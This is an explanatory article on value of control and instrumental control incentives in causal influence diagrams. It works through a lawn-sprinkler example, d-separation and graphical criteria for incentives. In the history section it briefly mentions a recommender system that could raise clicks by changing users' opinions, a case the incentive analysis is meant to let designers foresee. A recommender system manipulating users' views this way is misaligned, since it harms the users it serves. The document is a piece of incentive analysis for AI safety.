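# Value of control and instrumental control incentives in causal graphs

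## Decision problems as causal graphs

In the formal study of decision-making, value of control and the instrumental control incentive describe how a utility-maximising agent relates to a variable in its surroundings. A variable has value of control if the agent would gain from controlling it. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on the variable if its decision serves its utility through that variable. Often only one of these holds. For example, a man who wants wet grass would gain from controlling the rain, so the rain has value of control. He has no instrumental control incentive on it, because nothing he does with his sprinkler changes the rain. Both hold for the wetness of the grass, because he cares about it and can change it.

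Both concepts belong to a tradition of drawing decision problems as graphs. Decision analysts have used these graphs, called influence diagrams, since the 1970s. Howard and Matheson's original article on them circulated as a technical report from 1981 but was formally published only in 2005 (Horvitz, 2005, *From the Guest Editor*). The diagrams were meant to help people make better decisions, and value of control began as a tool for that purpose. It measured how much a decision maker would gain from influencing a variable, much as the older value of information measured the gain from knowing it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead used the diagrams to predict what a machine learning system would do if training made it good at its objective, and introduced the instrumental control incentive. One of its examples is a recommender system that picks posts to maximise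 a user's clicks. Its designers would like to know, before they build it, whether it could get more clicks by changing the user's opinions.

### A lawn, a forecast and a sprinkler

Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain these ideas with a Mr Jones, who reads the weather forecast and then decides whether to water his lawn. A version of his problem with invented numbers will serve as the running example. It has five variables:

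- R is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. Rain has probability 0.4.
- F is the forecast, 1 for rain and 0 for dry. It matches R with probability 0.75, whatever the weather.
- D is Jones's decision, 1 to run the sprinkler and 0 to leave it off. He sees F first.
- G is 1 if the grass is wet, which happens if R or D is 1.
- U is his utility, 10G − 4D. Wet grass is worth 10 to him and running the sprinkler costs 4.

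The problem's graph has six arrows: R → F, R → G, F → D, D → G, G → U and D → U. D is a decision node, which the agent sets. R, F and G are chance nodes, which the environment determines, and U is a utility node. A graph may have several utility nodes, in which case the agent maximises their sum. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows, and no sequence of arrows may lead from a node back to itself. A graph that meets these conditions, and whose arrows follow the direction of causation, is a causal influence diagram.

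An arrow's meaning depends on the kind of node it enters. An arrow into a chance or utility node represents direct causation, so the graph has R → G because rain wets grass. An arrow into a decision node, called an information arrow, represents something the agent has observed by the time it decides. Jones knows the forecast but not yet the weather, so the graph has F → D but not R → D. Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, warns against reading information arrows as a list of what a decision depends on. Jones's best choice also depends on the price of water and the chance of rain, neither of which has an arrow into D.

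Questions about control require arrows that point from cause to effect. Shachter gives the example of a fuel tank and its gauge. An arrow from tank to gauge can represent the same probabilities as an arrow from gauge to tank, because the state of each is evidence about the other. But if the second arrow is read causally, it implies that pushing the needle to "full" fills the tank. Similarly, in the lawn example, reversing R → F is harmless if we only want to infer rain from the forecast, but read causally, the reversed arrow implies that Jones could change the weather by writing the forecast himself. Everitt and colleagues therefore require every arrow outside the decision to be causal, including those upstream of it, where older definitions of a causal influence diagram required less.

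### Functions, noise and policies

A graph doesn't show how strong the influences are or whether they are positive or negative. A structural causal influence model adds this information. It consists of the graph, a function for every variable except the decision, and a noise term for each variable, with a probability distribution under which the noise terms are independent. Each function takes the values of the variable's parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and its own noise term, and returns the variable's value. All randomness in the model comes from the noise terms. For instance, the forecast's noise term equals 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise, and its function returns R when the noise is 0 and the opposite of R when the noise is 1. Because the noise terms are independent, any hidden common cause of two variables must have its own node in the graph.

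Conditional probabilities would be enough to work out what Jones should do. The functions are needed to answer what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Carey (2024) illustrates this in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* with two models of a lawn, and the following example is a variant. Suppose nine in ten lawns stay healthy when watered, and one in ten when not. In the first model, nine in ten lawns need water and the tenth thrives only if dry. In the second, eight in ten need water, one survives regardless and one dies regardless. Both models give the same success rates with and without water, so no watering experiment can tell them apart by those rates. But they differ on whether a lawn that was watered and did well would also have done well without water. In the first model it would not have, while in the second there is a one in nine chance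 that it would. The definition of the instrumental control incentive relies on hypotheticals of this kind.

The decision variable has no function until the agent supplies one, called a policy. A policy maps what the agent observes, and possibly a private noise term for randomising, to a decision. Once the agent has a policy, every variable has a function, so the model determines an expected utility. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives a higher expected utility.

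If Jones runs the sprinkler, the grass is certain to be wet and his utility is 10 − 4 = 6. If he leaves it off, he gets 10 when it rains and 0 otherwise, so his expected utility is 10 times the probability of rain given the forecast.

| Forecast | Probability of this forecast | Probability of rain given it | Sprinkler on | Sprinkler off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = 0 (dry) | 0.55 | 0.10 / 0.55 ≈ 0.18 | 6 | ≈ 1.8 |
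| F = 1 (rain) | 0.45 | 0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 0.67 | 6 | ≈ 6.7 |

So he should run the sprinkler when F = 0 and leave it off when F = 1. His expected utility is then 0.55 × 6 + 0.45 × 6.67 = 6.3. Without the forecast, he would have to make the same choice every day. Always running the sprinkler gives 6.0 and never running it gives 4.0, so he would always run it. The forecast is therefore worth 0.3 to him. This value is small because, on days with a forecast of rain, leaving the sprinkler off is only two-thirds of a point better than running it.

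### Interventions

An intervention replaces a variable's function and leaves every other function unchanged. A hard intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function with a constant. Suppose a prankster fixes Jones's forecast at rain, do(F = 1). The weather does not change, since no arrow leads from F to R. Jones, still following his policy, never turns the sprinkler on, and his expected utility falls to 10 × 0.4 = 4. If he had known about the prank, he would have run the sprinkler every day, for an expected utility of 6.0. Anyone calculating the effect of an intervention therefore has to specify whether the policy stays fixed or the agent gets to choose again.

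A soft intervention replaces a variable's function with any other function of the same parents and the same noise term. Hard interventions are a special case, because constants count as functions. Setting F = R, so that the forecast is always right, is a soft intervention on the forecast. Making the forecast respond to the sprinkler is not, because D is not a parent of F.

Value of control compares the best the agent can do through its decisions alone with the best it could do if it also chose a soft intervention on the variable. Defining the instrumental control incentive requires a nested counterfactual, which sets one variable to the value it would have had under a different decision while keeping the actual decision everywhere else.

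### When information can flow

Jones notices whether his newspaper arrives in the morning. We know from common sense that this doesn't help him with watering. The standard way to show this from the graph alone is d-separation, which tests whether one variable can carry information about another, given what the agent already knows.

It works on paths. A path here is any chain of arrows joining two nodes, whichever way the individual arrows point, because information travels against arrows as easily as along them: wet ground is evidence of rain. Knowing the values of some set of variables can block a path or open it, by these rules:

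- At a node where the path passes straight through (A → B → C) or branches outwards (A ← B → C), information flows unless B is known.
- At a node where two arrows meet head to head (A → B ← C), called a collider, information flows only if B, or something downstream of B, is known.

If what is known blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them.

The collider rule surprises people, and Shachter has a good example of it. A visitor at a friend's house starts to sneeze. The cause might be a cold, or it might be her allergy to cats, if there is a cat. A cat would also scratch the furniture. The path from the cold to the scratches is cold → sneezing ← allergic reaction ← cat → scratches. Before she sneezes, scratched furniture is no evidence about whether she has a cold, because sneezing is a collider and blocks the path. Once she has sneezed, the path is open, and the scratches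 make a cold less likely because they suggest that a cat set off her allergy. If she then sees the cat, the path closes again, because the scratches were relevant only as evidence of a cat.

If the known variables d-separate X from Y, then X and Y are independent given those variables in every model with that graph, whatever its functions and probabilities. Otherwise, as Carey notes, X and Y are dependent given those variables in almost all models with the graph.

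### Observations that cannot help

The smallest case is the graph O → D → U, in which the agent observes O, decides D and receives U. The only path from O to U runs through D, and knowing D blocks it. Hence the expected utility of a decision d is the same number whatever O turned out to be:

E[U | D = d, O = o] = E[U | D = d].

The decision that maximises the right-hand side is then best for every value of O, so an agent that always takes it loses nothing by ignoring O. This argument uses only the model's graph.

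An observation X is non-requisite if the decision and the other observations together d-separate X from every utility node downstream of the decision. Otherwise X is requisite. Utility nodes that the decision cannot affect do not count, since knowing about them would not help the agent choose. *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (Lauritzen and Nilsson, 2001) gave this definition for problems with any number of decisions.

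The forecast is requisite for Jones because the path F ← R → G → U stays open when he knows D, since he knows neither R nor G. The newspaper, added as a node N with the single arrow N → D, is non-requisite because all its paths to utility are blocked. Those that leave D forwards, such as N → D → G → U, are blocked at D, which is known. The only other path is N → D ← F ← R → G → U. Knowing D opens this path at D, which is a collider, but knowing F blocks it at F, which is not.

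The minimal reduction of a graph is what remains after deleting every arrow from a non-requisite observation into the decision. In the graph with the newspaper, this removes N → D, leaving N with no outgoing arrows. Lauritzen and Nilsson proved that each graph has only one minimal reduction, so the order of deletion does not matter. The algorithm in Shachter's *Bayes-Ball* (1998) finds the requisite observations in time proportional to the number of nodes and arrows.

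The reduction is useful because every model with a single decision has an optimal policy that uses only the requisite observations. Everitt and colleagues prove this lemma by construction. They start with any optimal policy and pick one combination of values for the non-requisite observations that has some chance of occurring. They then define a new policy that always acts as the old one would have acted on seeing that combination. The new policy ignores the non-requisite observations but loses no utility, because those observations carry no information about the utilities the decision can affect. A decision that was best for the chosen combination is therefore equally good for all the others.

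That argument has a gap. The definition classifies each observation as non-requisite assuming the agent keeps all the others, but an agent might be able to do without either of two observations and not without both. For example, if two thermometers always agree, an agent can ignore either one as long as it keeps the other. The proof closes the gap with a property that d-separation has and ordinary probabilistic independence can lack. If a graph d-separates utility from each of two observations given the other, it d-separates utility from the pair. In the thermometer graph, each thermometer has its own open path to utility through the temperature, so both are requisite and the agent keeps both.

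The lemma guarantees only that at least one optimal policy ignores the non-requisite observations. If running the sprinkler cost Jones exactly 10/3, he would be indifferent about running it on days with a forecast of rain, and a policy that based his choice on the newspaper's arrival on those days would also be optimal. This is one reason definitions of incentives tend to concern what holds under all optimal policies.

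### What a rule about graphs can establish

Many different models can share the same graph. If the cost of the sprinkler drops from 4 to 3, the arrows don't change, but Jones now does best to run it every day, because he gets 7 for certain, compared with 6.67 if he trusts a forecast of rain. The forecast is now worthless to him, although it is just as accurate. A graph therefore cannot establish that an observation is valuable, only that it could be. A graph "admits" an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it. The sprinkler graph admits a valuable forecast, since the forecast is valuable in the model with a cost of 4.

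A criterion for ruling out incentives from a graph alone is sound if the incentives it rules out are absent from every model with that graph. It is complete if every incentive it does not rule out is present in at least one model with that graph. A criterion can be trivially sound by ruling out nothing, or trivially complete by ruling out everything.

The soundness of the rule that non-requisite observations have no value follows from d-separation and was known by the late 1990s. Completeness took longer to prove. It requires constructing, for every graph with a requisite observation, a model in which seeing that observation raises the best attainable expected utility. An open path guarantees only a model in which the observation and the utility are dependent, which is not enough. In the cheaper sprinkler example, Jones can still learn about the rain from the forecast, but it does not change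 what he should do. For the simplest graph, X → D → U with a further arrow X → U, *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) makes X a fair coin and gives the agent a utility of 1 for matching it. An agent that sees the coin gets 1, and one that does not gets 0.5 on average. Everitt and colleagues gave a construction for every graph with one decision, after a 1999 attempt by Nielsen and Jensen had failed. Two other groups found the same result independently.

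With several decisions, the rule is no longer complete for every kind of observation. Van Merwijk and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes decision D, observes it, and then makes decision D′, where both decisions affect utility. D is requisite for D′ according to the graph, but observing D never has any value because the agent can fix the best first decision in advance and does not need to observe it.

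## What control of an uncertain variable is worth

Suppose a clairvoyant offers to tell Jones each morning whether it will rain. He would leave the sprinkler off on rainy days and get 10, and run it on dry days and get 6, so his expected utility would be 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6. With only the forecast, his expected utility is 6.3, so the clairvoyant is worth 7.6 − 6.3 = 1.3 a day. Now suppose a wizard offers to make it rain every day. Jones could leave the sprinkler off and always get 10, so the wizard is worth 10 − 6.3 = 3.7 a day. No other offer could be worth more, because 10 is the highest utility he can get.

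In the 1960s, Ronald Howard worked out how to price information. His value of clairvoyance is the most a decision maker should pay to observe a variable before deciding. The value of control, the most they should pay a wizard to set the variable, came later. Everitt and colleagues trace it to Ross Shachter in 1986 and James Matheson in 1990. Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986) gave an algorithm that solves a diagram without first turning it into a decision tree, so an analyst could change the diagram and solve it again. Matheson's chapter used influence diagrams to price both information and control.

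*Value of Evidence on Influence Diagrams* (Ezawa, 1994) reworks one of Matheson's examples, in which a spacecraft can land on Mars or on Venus. The mission succeeds with probability 0.6 either way. Success is worth 100 on Venus and 50 on Mars, while failure is worth −10 on Venus and 10 on Mars. Without help, the planners should choose Venus, for an expected value of 56. A wizard who guaranteed success would raise that to 100, so control is worth 44. A clairvoyant would let them switch to Mars when the mission was going to fail, for an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64, so information is worth only 8. Given these values, an analyst would look for ways to make the landing more reliable before paying for studies of whether it will work.

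Controlling a variable is sometimes worth only slightly more than observing it. *The Value of Information and Control*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, describes an agent that must decide whether to report a fire when someone may have tampered with the alarm. Knowing whether there was tampering is worth 1.7 to the agent, and controlling it is worth 1.9. The agent should therefore pay at most 1.7 for a tampering sensor, while the 1.9 helps to estimate what security guards would be worth.

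Ezawa computes the value of clairvoyance and the value of control from the same changes in expected value. Learning that the mission will succeed raises its expected value by 44, and learning that it will fail lowers it by 46. The average of these changes, weighted by their probabilities, is 8, the value of clairvoyance, and the larger change, 44, is the value of control. The same method works for Jones's rain, where the two changes are +3.7 and −0.3 and their average is 1.3. But the method treats making something happen as equivalent to finding out that it will happen, which is harmless for rain but gives the wrong answer for the forecast.

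### Why the price is a difference

Each of these prices is the value of the decision diagram with the wizard's help minus the value of the diagram without it. Strictly, the most a buyer should pay is the fee that leaves her as well off as if she had turned the wizard away. That fee can differ from the price calculated by subtraction, because paying it may change how she feels about risk.

Suppose a woman's utility is the square root of her money. Without the wizard she is sure of £100. With him she has an even chance of £324 or £484, which is as good to her as a sure £400, since the square roots are 18 and 22 and their average is 20. The most she should pay him is £288, which would leave her with £36 or £196. The square roots of those amounts average 10, which is also the square root of the £100 she has without him. This limit is less than the £300 difference between £400 and £100. If she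 paid £300, she would be left with £24 or £184, whose square roots average about 9.2, so she would do better to keep her £100.

The subtraction is exact if her utility has the delta property (*Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, 2019), which means that adding a fixed sum to every outcome of a gamble makes the gamble worth exactly that much more to her. Utility that is linear in money has this property, and so does exponential utility, because a fee then multiplies the utility of every outcome by the same factor and leaves her ranking of gambles unchanged. Shachter and Heckerman (2010), in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, assume linear or exponential utility. Shachter (1999), in *Efficient Value of Information Computation*, uses the difference while acknowledging that it is in general only an approximation. For Jones the difference is exact, as long as the wizard's fee reduces his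 utility in the same way as the cost of running the sprinkler.

### Forcing a value or choosing a function

Rain has no causes in Jones's diagram, so it is clear how the wizard should control it. The forecast is harder because its usefulness depends on how it responds to the weather. The wizard could fix the forecast so that it is the same every day, or change how it responds. Shachter and Heckerman price these two services separately.

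They first add a hypothetical decision to the diagram, with one setting for each value the variable can take and an "idle" setting that leaves the variable to its usual causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had used much the same device, which *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020) describes as an extra variable that either overrides the original variable's causes or has no effect. The value of do is the most a decision maker should pay to force the variable to its best value instead of leaving the decision idle.

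Forcing the forecast to a constant doesn't help Jones. As with a prank he knows about, he would run the sprinkler every day for 6.0, so the difference between the two diagrams is −0.3. He would turn the offer down, so control of the forecast is worth zero to him. Shachter and Heckerman also give a value of do of zero for a firm that sets its inventory by a forecast of demand. If the firm forces the forecast to read "highest demand", its sales don't rise. In the textbook's fire example, an agent that can make or prevent smoke, but cannot see whether there is a fire, does worse than one that leaves the smoke alone. Its expected utility falls from −22.6 to −23.2 because the smoke no longer works as a sensor.

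Shachter and Heckerman calculate what the other service is worth using a mapping variable, which specifies how a variable would respond to each combination of its parents' values. With two kinds of weather and two possible forecasts, there are four possible mappings from weather to forecast.

| Mapping | Forecast if dry | Forecast if rain | Jones's best expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "dry" | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
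| Always "rain" | 1 | 1 | 6.0 |
| Accurate | 0 | 1 | 7.6 |
| Reversed | 1 | 0 | 7.6 |

If nobody intervenes, the forecast follows the accurate mapping with probability 0.75 and the reversed one with probability 0.25. The value of control is what Jones would gain by choosing the mapping himself. He could choose either one, since a forecast he knows is reversed is as useful as an accurate one, and he would gain 7.6 − 6.3 = 1.3. This equals the value of clairvoyance on the rain, because he could work out the weather from the best possible forecast. He could not always do so if the forecast had fewer possible values than the variable it predicts.

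Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, define control without a mapping variable, as the choice of a soft intervention g. Written out, the value of control of X is

max over π and g of E[U | policy π, X set by g] − max over π of E[U | policy π],

where the agent picks its policy π together with g. The value of do can never exceed the value of control, as they point out, because forcing a value amounts to choosing a constant function. The price of this generality is a large search. The wet grass has only two parents with two values each, and it already has 2⁴ = 16 mappings.

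The value of control also depends on whether the agent sees the variable's parents. The textbook computes it by turning the variable into a decision, with its parents as observations that the agent remembers later. Suppose Jones has a neighbour who carries an umbrella exactly when it rains, and Jones can't see him. Choosing how the umbrella responds to rain is worth nothing to Jones, since the umbrella affects nothing he cares about. But if the umbrella became a decision that Jones made after seeing the rain, he would still know about the rain when he made his decision about the sprinkler, and would gain 1.3. In the textbook's smoke example, an agent that controls the smoke and sees the fire gets −2.0, up from −22.6, entirely because it sees the fire.

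### The value of good news

Wizards of either kind can be hard to imagine, so Howard suggested a more passive measure, the value of revelation, which is the gain in expected utility from learning, before any decision, that the variable has taken its most favourable value. For Jones the better forecast is "rain", which raises his expected utility from 6.3 to 6.67, so the forecast's value of revelation is about 0.37. Ezawa's method gives the same figure for the value of controlling the forecast, but the correct value is 1.3.

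Nobody could sell Jones this gain, because a forecast of "dry" lowers his expected utility by 0.3, and since he sees the forecast every morning anyway, the good and bad news average out to zero. Shachter and Heckerman accept that revelation is hard to describe as something a person would pay for. Revelation is also undefined for any variable that the decision affects. For example, Jones cannot learn whether the grass will be wet before he decides about the sprinkler, because that may depend on his decision.

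| Variable | Value of do | Value of control | Value of revelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Forecast | −0.3 (0 if he can refuse) | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Wet grass | 3.7 | 3.7 | undefined |

The clairvoyant has the same trouble with variables that depend on the decision. If the planners ask whether the mission will succeed, the clairvoyant may answer that it would succeed on Venus and fail on Mars. The clairvoyant can reveal the mapping variable, which gives the outcome for each destination and is not affected by the choice of destination. An influence diagram is in Howard canonical form when every variable that a decision affects is a deterministic function of its parents and a mapping variable. All the uncertainty is then in variables that the decision maker cannot influence.

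Canonical form requires more information than most people have. Ezawa reworks the Mars and Venus problem assuming that the two landings would usually, but not always, have the same result. The value of clairvoyance rises from 8 to 9.84, although each landing still succeeds with probability 0.6. If the two results were independent, it would be 17.6. A spacecraft lands on only one planet, so no record of past missions could settle which of these figures is right. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues report that the statistician Philip Dawid objected to canonical form for this reason, since it requires modellers to specify deterministic relationships they may know nothing about. The objection doesn't apply to the value of control, which is 44 in all three versions and in general depends only on the conditional probability of each variable given its parents.

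### When the three values agree

Forcing rain, controlling it and learning of it are each worth 3.7. Shachter and Heckerman prove that these three values are equal for any variable without parents in a causal model, and for a variable with parents if it d-separates them from utility.

Their example of a variable with a parent is the chain exposure → infection → health. Once we know whether a person is infected, learning whether they were exposed doesn't change what we expect about their health. So finding out that someone is uninfected and making them uninfected lead to the same expectations about their health, and revelation is worth as much as do. If the wizard can keep everyone free of infection, there is also no reason to treat exposed and unexposed people differently. The best mapping from exposure to infection is therefore a constant, and control is worth as much as do.

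Jones's forecast fails the condition because its parent, the rain, also affects utility through the grass. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The wet grass fails it too, because the cost of one of its parents, the sprinkler, affects utility separately, but forcing the grass to be wet is still the best way to control it.

The values can diverge widely, as an example about income tax shows. Suppose a woman has a job with probability 0.9. If she has one, she earns 100 and pays 30 in tax. Otherwise she earns nothing and pays no tax. Her expected disposable income is 63. Exempting her from tax would raise it to 90, but learning that she will pay no tax would lower it to zero, because it would mean she has no job. Shachter and Heckerman use this case, without the figures, to distinguish choosing to pay no tax from learning that you will pay none. If she already knew her income, the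 three measures would agree, since she would learn nothing new about it from her tax bill.

Revealing a variable can also be worth more than controlling it. If Jones learned that his neighbour was carrying the umbrella, he would know that it was going to rain and would gain 3.7, but controlling the umbrella would still be worth nothing.

### Wishes with side effects

All these calculations assume that the wizard changes one variable and that any other changes result from that one. Shachter and Heckerman call this a direct intervention. *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations* (Matheson and Matheson, 2005) calls the property purity and uses it to correct earlier calculations of the value of control.

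Shachter and Heckerman illustrate an impure intervention with W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902). A man is granted three wishes and asks for money, which he receives as a result of his son's death. In the diagram he had in mind, the wish affected only his wealth, and through it his happiness. The actual diagram had a second arrow from the wish to his family's safety. An analyst who calculated the value of the wish from the first diagram would have reached a badly wrong answer even with the correct subtraction. A software upgrade that fixes known bugs but introduces new ones is a smaller example of the same problem. If making rain also brought hail that did 5 units of damage, Jones would end up with 10 − 5 = 5, and would be better off with his forecast and his sprinkler.

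Whether an action is a pure intervention can depend on the person as well as on the action. Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, imagine giving someone a large sum of money and telling him that it is stolen. If he doesn't care where his money comes from, this is a pure intervention on his wealth. For most people it is not, because knowing that the money is stolen would directly affect their happiness. They conclude more generally that we must already know something about causes and effects before we can say whether an action is a pure intervention. Calculating the value of control therefore can't replace finding out what a real action would do.

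### Control that works half the time

Matheson and Matheson's other property, quality, measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how well an intervention works. They worry that perfect control of a variable may be worth a great deal while slightly imperfect control is worth little. An analyst who considered only perfect control could then recommend the wrong project.

A cloud-seeding company in place of the wizard would have only partial control over the weather. Its method brings rain half the time and otherwise leaves the weather unchanged, which raises the chance of rain from 0.4 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The forecast is now "rain" with probability 0.6, and on those days rain follows with probability 0.875. On the other days the chance of rain is about 0.44, still low enough that Jones uses the sprinkler. He therefore still follows the forecast, and gets 0.6 × 8.75 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.65 on average. Seeding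 is worth 1.35, a little more than a third of the 3.7 that perfect control is worth.

The shortfall arises because he doesn't know whether the seeding has worked. If he could tell, he would leave the sprinkler off after a success, for a utility of 10, and follow the forecast after a failure, for 6.3. His expected utility would be 8.15, a gain of 1.85, which is half of 3.7. As it is, he runs the sprinkler needlessly on many days when it turns out to rain. He trusts the seeding enough to leave the sprinkler off altogether only when its success rate passes about 0.7, and the value of seeding climbs steeply from there.

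Partial control of the forecast that halves its error rate, from 0.25 to 0.125, raises Jones's expected utility by 0.65, to 6.95. This gain is exactly half the value of a perfect forecast, because he uses the better forecast in the same way as the old one. The value of control shrinks faster for one variable than for the other as the quality of control falls, which can't be seen from the values of perfect control alone (3.7 for rain and 1.3 for the forecast).

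### Control or intervention

Lu and Druzdzel (2002), in *Causal Models, Value of Intervention, and Search for Opportunities*, introduced the value of intervention and argued that it was more general than the value of control. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues reply that the two are the same quantity, and that Lu and Druzdzel argued for its generality "seemingly incorrectly". Whether it is more general depends on how control is defined. Ezawa's calculation only picks the best outcome of a variable, so a measure that allowed changes to how the variable responds to its causes would be more general. But Shachter and Heckerman's definition already covers every such change to a single variable, so another measure could hardly be broader unless it allowed interventions on several variables at once or interventions with side effects.

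Everitt, Ortega and colleagues wanted the word "incentive" to help predict what an agent would do, but a positive value of control doesn't always predict that. Jones will do nothing about the rain, however much he would gain from controlling it. They therefore called a positive value of control an "intervention incentive", because "intervention" suggests a change made from outside the model, whereas "control" suggests something the agent could do within it. Their stricter causal reading of arrows also let them consider control of any variable without first adding a decision with an idle setting. They asked which variables could have a positive value of control given only the graph, rather than how much that control was worth.

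## Which variables can have a positive value of control

We needed every probability and payoff in Jones's problem to calculate that control of the forecast is worth 1.3 to him. A system's designer rarely has such numbers, but can often say which variables affect which. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues found a rule that uses only the arrows in any graph with one decision to determine which variables can have a positive value of control.

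### The condition as an inequality

In a model with one decision, a variable X other than the decision has positive value of control if

max over π of E[U | policy π] < max over π and g of E[U | policy π, X set by g].

*Agent Incentives* gives this definition, where π ranges over all policies, g ranges over all soft interventions on X, and U is the sum of the utility nodes. The definition excludes the decision because the agent already controls it fully.

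The agent can choose g to be the function X already has, so the right-hand side can't be smaller than the left, and the value of control is never negative. An intervention can still do harm, as forcing the forecast to a constant does, but an agent that controls the forecast would not choose it.

The published definitions differ over what g can be. In 2019 it was a new probability distribution for X given its parents. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) made it a function of the parents alone, and *Agent Incentives* lets it also use X's noise term. These differences don't affect the value of control. Under any given policy, a random choice among several functions yields an average of their expected utilities, which can't exceed the largest of them. Randomness therefore never helps, so it is enough to search the functions of the parents alone, such as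 the four mappings for the forecast.

The name has changed more than the concept. Carey and colleagues still used the 2019 name, "intervention incentive", in 2020. *Agent Incentives* returned to the decision analysts' term, "value of control", and reserved "incentive" for concepts that concern the agent's own decision. The older papers also call the minimal reduction the "trimmed graph" or "reduced graph".

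### The rule

In a graph with one decision, a variable X can have a positive value of control exactly when the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility node. A directed path follows every arrow forwards. Every node counts as having a directed path to itself, so utility nodes always meet this condition.

To apply the rule, we delete the arrows from non-requisite observations into the decision, then follow the remaining arrows forwards from X to see whether they reach utility. In Jones's graph, rain passes because of the path R → G → U, and the wet grass because of G → U. The forecast also passes. Both of its directed paths to utility, F → D → G → U and F → D → U, go through Jones's decision, but the arrow F → D remains because the forecast is requisite. The newspaper fails because its only arrow leads into the decision, and the minimal reduction doesn't contain that arrow.

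A variable that passes the test has a positive value of control in at least one model with the graph, but not necessarily in all of them. If the sprinkler cost nothing to run, Jones would run it every day and always get 10, so control of the rain, the forecast or the grass would be worth nothing. A variable can also have a positive value of control in a model where observing it is worthless. With a sprinkler that costs 3, Jones ignores the forecast and gets 7. A perfect forecast would give him 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 7 = 8.2, so control of the forecast is worth 1.2.

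An older condition requires only that X be an ancestor of a utility node, meaning that X has a directed path to utility in the full graph. This condition is sound because, as Shachter and Heckerman explain, if a variable has no directed path to utility, intervening on it cannot change utility, so its value of do and value of control are both zero. The condition rules out the neighbour's umbrella, which has no outgoing arrows.

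But the ancestor condition is not complete, because it doesn't rule out the newspaper, which has the directed path N → D → G → U in the full graph. Everitt, Fox and colleagues use the newspaper to show what the newer rule adds. Jones could water the lawn depending on whether the newspaper arrives, and then whoever controlled the newspaper would control the sprinkler, but he has nothing to gain from such a policy.

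### Why a variable that fails has no value

The soundness proof relies on the lemma that some optimal policy ignores all non-requisite observations. Suppose X has no directed path to utility in the minimal reduction, and let g be any soft intervention on X in any model with the graph.

1. Replacing X's function with g gives a new model with the same graph, because g takes no inputs that X did not already have. The same observations are therefore non-requisite in the new model.
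2. By the lemma, the new model has an optimal policy that ignores the non-requisite observations. Call it π′.
3. When the agent follows π′, influence travels only along the arrows of the minimal reduction. No directed path leads from X to utility there, so swapping X's function leaves every utility node as it was, whatever values the noise terms take.
4. It follows that π′ earns exactly as much in the original model as in the new one. The best policy in the original model earns at least as much as π′, so g has not raised the maximum.

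Since g was arbitrary, no soft intervention on X raises the maximum, and the value of control is zero.

The proof requires π′ to be optimal in the new model, not just in the old one. The 2019 version of the proof is shorter and relies on the claim that non-requisite observations "can never affect the optimal decision", which is too strong if taken literally. Suppose the newspaper has always arrived, and Jones's policy is to follow the forecast when the newspaper arrives and do the opposite when it doesn't. This policy is optimal because the second half never applies. If somebody then stopped the newspaper and Jones kept to his policy, he would do badly. An intervention on a non-requisite observation can therefore change what an optimal policy earns, but it can't raise the most that any policy could earn.

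The result of the first step also depends on whether the graph is drawn correctly. If the newspaper came only on dry days, Jones could tell exactly what the weather was going to be, and arranging this would be worth 1.3 to him. A soft intervention can't make deliveries depend on rain in the original graph, because rain is not a parent of the newspaper there. But if the weather can affect deliveries, the graph should include R → N. The newspaper is then requisite, because the path N ← R → G → U is open, and the newspaper passes the rule.

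### Why a variable that passes can have value

For the criterion to be complete, every variable X that passes it must have a positive value of control in at least one model. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues build these models in two ways, depending on whether X can affect utility other than through the decision.

If a directed path runs from X to a utility variable without passing through the decision, a simple model gives X a positive value of control. In this model, X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and all other utilities are zero. The agent gets 0.5 on average whatever it decides. If it could set X to 1, it would always get 1, so control of X is worth 0.5. The agent's decision has no effect in this model, which is allowed because a function may ignore some of its inputs.

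If every directed path from X goes through the decision, control of X can help only by giving the agent better information. The minimal reduction keeps arrows into the decision only from requisite observations, so X must either be a requisite observation or lie upstream of one. The simplest case has a hidden variable S that affects both the observation X and the utility:

S → X → D → U, with a further arrow S → U.

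Let S be a fair coin that comes up −1 or 1, let the agent choose D = −1 or D = 1, and let U = D × S, so the agent gets 1 if it matches the coin and −1 if it doesn't. The agent sees only X, the output of a broken sensor, which is always 0. It can only guess, so its expected utility is 0. The soft intervention X = S repairs the sensor, after which the agent matches the coin every time and gets 1. The value of control of X is therefore 1.

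A small change covers variables upstream of the observation. Let the observation be O = X × S, where X is 0 by default. X acts like a sensor's on/off switch. The agent learns nothing from O while X is 0, but an intervention that sets X to 1 makes O equal to S.

The construction has to cope with one more complication, because information can also reach the agent through a collider. Suppose S is a secret message and K is a key, both fair coins with values −1 and 1. The agent sees the coded message C = K × S and a copy X of the key, and again gets U = D × S. The open path from X to utility is X ← K → C ← S → U. From C alone the agent learns only whether the message and the key match, which leaves both messages equally likely. With the key as well, it can multiply the two observations:

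X × C = K × K × S = S.

If X is fixed at 0, the agent has the coded message but no key, so it has to guess. Restoring X = K is again worth 1. If an open path contains many colliders, the general construction makes each collider the product of its two neighbours on the path. The agent can then recover the hidden coin by multiplying all its observations, but only if they include X.

### Power over the outcome and better information

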